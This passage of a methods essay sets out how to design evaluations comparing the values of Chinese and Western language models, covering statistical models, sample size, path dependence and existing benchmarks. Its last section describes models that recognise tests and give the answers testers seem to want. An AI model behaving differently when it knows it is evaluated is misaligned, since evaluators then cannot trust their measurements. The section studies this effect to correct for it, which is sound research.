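| Model | Ten per origin, from at least five developers each |
| Prompt language | English or Chinese |
| Persona | None, American or Chinese |
| Wording | Four phrasings with the same meaning |
| Step | 1 to 5 |
| Version | The current release and the one before it |

Testing every combination requires 12,000 decisions per release, or 480,000 for 20 models with two releases each. That number is manageable by the standards of this field. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models.

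The persona factor could have more settings, since Wedgwood and colleagues found that role play, prediction and a user's mention of their country have different effects. They also point out that these framings should not change the answer to a factual question, such as whether a 20-year-old American woman is old enough to drive. Including a few such questions would show whether a framing is confusing the model.

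Every model should have the same reasoning setting, or reasoning becomes an eighth factor. Zhang and colleagues found that models scored slightly higher on achievement and hedonism when they reasoned step by step before answering. The models also became 10% to 14% less sensitive to economic pressure, social norms and hierarchy in the prompt, but 13% more sensitive to risk. If the Chinese models reasoned and the Western ones didn't, that setting could explain some of the gap between them.

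Zhang and colleagues called a model's version "essential metadata" because successive releases in one family had different value profiles. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) has some of the data needed to study these differences. Its 14,800 responses come from ten models, including an older and a newer release from each of OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. But three of those four pairs are Chinese, so any comparison of how Chinese and American models change would have OpenAI as its only American developer. ByteDance's newer model is a "Lite" edition and its older one isn't, so a difference between them might come from size rather than version.

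### The statistical model

Let O be ½ for a Chinese model and −½ for a Western one. The evaluator can then fit

score = b₀ + b₁O + b₂L + b₃P + b₄W + b₅K + b₆V + b₇(O × L) + … + D + M + MV + MW + MK + Q + MQ + e

L, P, W, K and V stand for language, persona, wording, step and version. The dots stand for the other interactions. Each b is an average effect. The origin gap, b₁, is how much more often Chinese models favor family duty than Western ones do, and b₇ is how much that gap changes when the prompt is in Chinese.

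The remaining terms let individual developers, models and stories differ from the average. The analysis estimates a variance for each term, which shows how widely they differ:

| Term | What a large variance would mean |
|---|---|
| D (developer) | Companies in the same country build models with different values |
| M (model) | One company's models differ from each other |
| MV (model × version) | Some models change much more than others between releases |
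| MW (model × wording) | Rewording moves different models in different directions |
| MK (model × step) | Models respond differently as decisions accumulate |
| Q (story) | Some stories push every model towards the same choice |
| MQ (model × story) | A model's preference depends on the story |
| e (residual) | Identical runs give different answers |

The average change between releases (b₆) and the variance of MV measure different kinds of instability. If every new release favors family duty 10 points less than its predecessor, b₆ is large and the variance of MV is zero. If half the models rise by 10 points and half fall by 10, b₆ is zero because the changes cancel out, so an evaluator who reported only the average would miss the large variance of MV and call the models stable.

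Models are nested within developers, since each model belongs to one company and each company to one origin. Without D, the analysis would treat five models from one company as five independent pieces of evidence about its country. For single yes-or-no decisions, the evaluator would use the logistic version of this statistical model, which has the same structure but predicts the odds of each choice.

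### How many models are enough

Suppose models from the same origin differ by a standard deviation of 0.10. With ten models per origin, the standard error of the origin gap is

√(0.10²/10 + 0.10²/10) ≈ 0.045

A gap has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so this study couldn't distinguish a gap below about 0.09 from chance. It would have an 80% probability of detecting a true gap of about 0.13.

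The 0.10 figure is a reasonable guess. In Negru and colleagues' debate-statement results, the standard deviation among models from the same country was about 0.09 after conversion to a 0-to-1 scale.

Repeating the questions hardly reduces the standard error. With 10 models per origin, each making 100 decisions that are close to evenly split, random variation in the answers raises the standard error to 0.050. With 10,000 decisions per model it falls to 0.045, and more repetition can't lower it further. Doubling the number of models to 20 per origin reduces it to 0.035, even with only 100 decisions each. Surveying more people makes the human averages more precise but doesn't change how much the models differ from each other.

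A gap between origins is harder to detect when some models come from the same company. Suppose each origin's ten models come from five companies, two from each, and half of the variance lies between companies. The standard error rises to 0.055, and the smallest gap that would stand out rises to nearly 0.13, because the comparison rests on only ten independent companies.

Detecting a gap of 0.05 with 80% probability would take about 64 independent models per origin. China may have enough developers to come close, but the American frontier is mostly three firms. Ten models might include every important one from a country, and if the claim is only about those models, their measured gap needs no allowance for sampling. But anyone who says the gap exists *because* the developers are Chinese is also predicting what the next Chinese model will be like, so the variation between models matters.

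The same design is much better at measuring how a model's answers change between languages. Each model answers in both English and Chinese, so subtracting one score from the other removes the model's baseline. If the size of this shift varies across models with a standard deviation of 0.05, an evaluator with ten models per origin can detect a difference of about 0.045 between the average shifts of Chinese and Western models. An evaluator with a limited budget would do well to make this comparison the main question.

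### Separating a model's own history from the story

In the five-step dilemmas of Wu and colleagues, a change between steps 1 and 5 may come from the model's earlier choices or from the new problem it faces. To separate the two, the evaluator runs each story twice, once with a record of what the model chose at each earlier step and once with the same events and facts but no record. The events have to make sense whatever the model chose. For example, if a daughter is offered a job and her mother later falls ill, the illness must be plausible whether or not the daughter took the job.

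Here is an example with invented numbers, showing how often a model favors family duty:

| | Step 1 | Step 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With its own earlier choices | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
| Same story, choices deleted | 70% | 58% | −12 points |
| Path dependence | | | −8 points |

The 12-point drop comes from the story, since it happens even when the model has no record of its choices. The other 8 points come from path dependence, the effect of the model's record of its own choices. An evaluator who ran only the first version would have attributed all 20 points to path dependence.

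Nothing comes before step 1, so the two versions are identical there and can share one set of answers. Sharing them also makes the estimate more precise. If each percentage is based on 400 independent decisions, the 95% margin of error on the 8-point effect is about ±7 points. Measuring step 1 separately for each version would increase the margin to about ±9 points, and the effect would no longer be distinguishable from chance.

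Path dependence could mean several things. A model might favor freedom at step 5 because it has already done a lot for the mother, which many people would find reasonable, or because it repeats its last choice. Giving the model a randomly assigned record of earlier choices would help distinguish these explanations. If a record of dutiful choices makes the model less dutiful, it is compensating, but if it becomes more dutiful, it is sticking to a pattern.

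### Controls

Shuffling the incidents separates the effect of their position from the effect of their content. The incidents must make sense in any order, such as a hospital bill, a brother's unfair offer and a second job. Five incidents have 120 possible orders, but ten can be chosen so that each incident appears in each position equally often and directly follows every other incident equally often.

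Most multi-step tests steadily increase the pressure on a model, so the evaluator should add branches in which the pressure eases. If a model moves from duty towards freedom as the burdens of duty grow, and moves back as they shrink, it is responding to those burdens. If it doesn't move back, its earlier choices may be influencing its later ones. The stakes alone can have a large effect. When Zhang and colleagues varied social pressure over five levels, prompts about social norms significantly changed scores on eight of Schwartz's ten values, and prompts about hierarchy changed scores on six.

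Half of the runs should offer a neutral option. Some of the persona runs should name the wrong country, such as Peru in place of China, to check whether the country's name affects the answers.

For the language comparison, one translator translates the stories into Chinese, and another, who hasn't seen the originals, translates them back into English. Bilingual readers usually compare the two English versions for changes in meaning. The evaluator should also give both English versions to the models. If scores differ by 0.04 between them, a difference of 0.05 between English and Chinese is weak evidence that language affects the scores.

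Finally, people in both countries should take the same sequences in their own language. In each country, one group would make all five decisions, and another would read the story so far and make only the last. The difference between the two groups' last decisions would estimate path dependence in people. With about 1,000 people per group, each percentage would have a standard error of 1.6 points, well below the uncertainty from having only ten models per origin.

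### What existing approaches measure

Other researchers have built tests that change over time or use open-ended answers. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Raising the Bar*, developed GETA, short for Generative Evolving Testing of Values. They were worried that fixed tests leak into training data and become too easy. GETA works like an adaptive school exam, in which good answers lead to harder questions. The probability of an acceptable answer is

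p = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(a − b)))

where a is how well the model conforms to human values, b is the question's difficulty, and c is how sharply the question separates models above that difficulty from those below it. A language model writes new questions to match the current estimate of a. After GPT-3.5 struggled with its second question about virtue, the estimate fell from 1.51 to 1.41 and the next question was easier.

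The choice of method can reverse a model's ranking. A fixed test of social bias ranked Llama-2-7B the worst of eight models, none of them Chinese, while GETA ranked it the best. GETA's rankings also agreed better with those of outside safety leaderboards. But GETA measures whether a model avoids bias, toxicity and unethical answers, which assumes that some answers are acceptable and others aren't. Neither answer to the question about the job abroad is wrong, so that question has no difficulty level to estimate. GETA also gives the worst model in the group a score of 0 and the best a score of 1, so adding a new release can change the scores of models that haven't changed.

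*AdAEM* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2025) looks for questions on which models disagree. Starting from 1,535 general topics, its program rewrites questions to increase the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the values that different models express, focusing more on topics that have already produced large differences. The program used nine models from the United States, China and Europe to produce 12,310 questions, which the researchers used to compare 16 models. When they instructed OpenAI's o3-mini to favor a particular value, its score for that value rose by 31% and its scores for opposing values fell by 58%, so the test detects changes in the values a model expresses.

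AdAEM is useful for finding where models differ, but it is a poor measure of how much they differ because it favors questions that produce large differences. Suppose the gap between Chinese and Western models averages zero over all questions and varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average size of the gap, ignoring direction, is then 0.08. If an evaluator keeps only the tenth of the questions with the largest gaps, the average size rises to 0.21. An evaluator could use AdAEM to choose topics, but should estimate the gap on a random set of questions, using models that were not involved in the selection.

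Its scoring also does not account for which side a model takes. A classifier counts the values in the model's reasons, so a model that discusses family duty at length and then recommends the job abroad still gets credit for family duty. The final score is a win rate against the other models, with no human comparison. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their questions mainly concern English-speaking contexts.

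*Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the broadest of these projects, an online platform that scores 33 models on 27 dimensions from four systems, including Schwartz's values and moral foundations. The scores are based on the models' open-ended answers to automatically generated questions. The platform also compares each model's ten Schwartz scores with those of countries such as China and the United States. However, a correlation over ten values has to reach about 0.63 to be distinguishable from chance, so small differences in how well a model matches two countries mean little.

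The platform writes new questions when developers release new models. This keeps the test current, but a change in score could then come from either the model or the questions. Exam boards handle this with anchor questions, which stay the same from year to year. An evaluator could keep a secret set of anchors and also give the new questions to both the old and new releases on the same day. This comparison requires the old release to still be available, so it is easier with models whose weights can be downloaded.

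In both projects, the researchers also judge their tests partly by whether Chinese and American models score differently. Duan and colleagues call it counterintuitive that an older benchmark gave GLM-4 and GPT-4 equal scores on hedonism. Yao and colleagues treat the similar scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini on a fixed test as a sign that the test isn't sensitive enough. They may well be right, but models from the two countries might also be similar, as Haslett and colleagues found. A test can't show whether a model's origin matters if its designers rejected the versions that found no difference.

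### Values in real conversations

Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studies real conversations instead of invented questions. The researchers took 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgment. Claude identified 3,307 distinct values in its own responses, with safeguards to keep private details out of the results. The most common, such as helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations) and professionalism (22.9%), are about doing a job well and reveal little about culture. But Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" unusually often when giving relationship advice, which could matter to a woman asking about her mother. "Filial piety", the duty of children to their parents, was among the many rare values.

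A follow-up, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), covers two of the seven factors well. It analysed 309,815 conversations divided about equally among three Claude models and 20 languages. It condensed the values into four axes, such as warmth against rigor, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. On the axis from deference to caution, Opus 4.6 was 0.09 standard deviations towards deference and its successor, Opus 4.7, was 0.24 towards caution, a shift of about a third of a standard deviation. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and most rigorous in English and Russian.

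The adjustments can't remove every difference between people who write in Hindi and those who write in Russian. The four axes capture only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models studied, assigned the labels. Anthropic checked for language bias with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but couldn't rule it out. The labels apply to whole conversations, so they can't show whether a value faded as a conversation went on.

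| Approach | What it measures | Factors it covers | Main factors it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GETA | Conformity on bias, ethics and toxicity | Model | Origin, language, persona, step |
| AdAEM | Values on which models differ most | Model, and origin in part | Language, persona, step |
| Value Compass | Scores on 27 dimensions, compared with countries | Model, and origin and version in part | Language, persona, step |
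| Real conversations | Values in replies to Claude's users | Language and version | Origin, persona, wording, step |

No approach in the table follows a model through linked decisions. In these projects, "evolving" and "dynamic" mean that the questions change from one test to the next, but the model still answers each question separately.

### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Some changes are easy to classify. A model fails if it changes its advice because the options swap places, but not if it does so because of a new medical diagnosis. Differences between languages are harder to classify. Anthropic says that it doesn't yet know how much of this variation is desirable, and gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and may come away with different impressions of how good it is.

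In that case, the evaluator should score the verdict separately from the tone. Politeness differs between languages, so a warmer reply in Hindi may be good manners, but if the plan has a fatal flaw, the model should tell both people. The question about the job abroad has no correct answer, so the evaluator could check whether the model raises the same considerations in both languages, and whether its recommendations differ more between languages than Chinese and American participants differ from each other.

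The evaluator should publish such rules before collecting any data, a practice called pre-registration. Ten values, two languages and three personas give 60 possible comparisons between Chinese and Western models. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would look significant even if the models didn't differ. The plan should therefore name one main comparison, explain how the evaluator will handle refusals, and fix the rule for choosing models. For version stability, the rule might be to test every general-purpose model from the chosen companies within 30 days of its release, so that nobody can pick only the releases that support a preferred conclusion.

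### Moral categories from outside Western psychology

The scoring categories can also favor one culture. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes interdependence, social harmony and communal responsibility as central moral duties in cultures shaped by Confucian thought, but measures models with a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. Schwartz's theory does address such concerns. The 56 values in *ValueCompass* (2024), a separate project from Value Compass, come from Schwartz and include respect for tradition and protecting one's "face".

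The difficulty is more that the categories divide the same behavior differently. *Ren*, or humaneness, is a concern for others that people show partly by meeting the obligations of particular relationships, such as a daughter's to her mother. Moral foundations theory would split the same behavior into care, loyalty and authority. If a model recommends staying because a good daughter looks after her mother, one grader might label the answer "care" and another "authority". The difference in labels would then look like a change in the model's values.

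The evaluator could ask Chinese and American participants to explain their choices in their own words, and have researchers in each country build categories from those explanations. Graders would then label every model answer under both schemes. If Chinese models seem unstable under the American categories but stable under the Chinese ones, the categories are probably responsible for the apparent instability. The Chinese scheme needs testing too, since many people in China don't reason in Confucian terms. It is worth keeping if it predicts people's choices better than the existing categories do, but choosing it because Chinese models ought to sound Confucian would build a stereotype into the test.

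### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that models answer test questions as they would real ones. A model that recognises a test may give the answer the tester seems to want, and a list of survey questions is easy to recognise. In the Vals AI study of political questions, when models had to answer yes or no, more of them reasoned about which answer the tester expected. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) notes that models show social desirability bias on questionnaires, meaning they lean towards answers that make them look good.

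Keeping only the runs in which a model shows no sign of recognising the test could leave too few to analyse. If a model showed signs of recognising the test in 90% of 1,000 runs, only 100 would remain, and those might be unusual in other ways. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the filter could miss some runs. If newer models recognise tests more often than older ones, that difference could look like a change in values between versions.

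A better check is to present the same decision in versions that look progressively less like a test. The evaluator could present it as a survey item, then as a message from a worried daughter, and then as part of a longer task, such as helping her plan the coming year. If the difference between Chinese and Western models is about the same in all three, test recognition is unlikely to explain it. If the difference appears only in the survey version, it is weak evidence about the advice that users get.

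Real conversations are the best comparison for test results because they show how models behave in ordinary use. Anthropic has shown that a company can analyse these conversations without researchers reading them. If DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI ran the same analysis with the same labeling model and published the totals, evaluators could see whether the differences their tests find also appear in real conversations.
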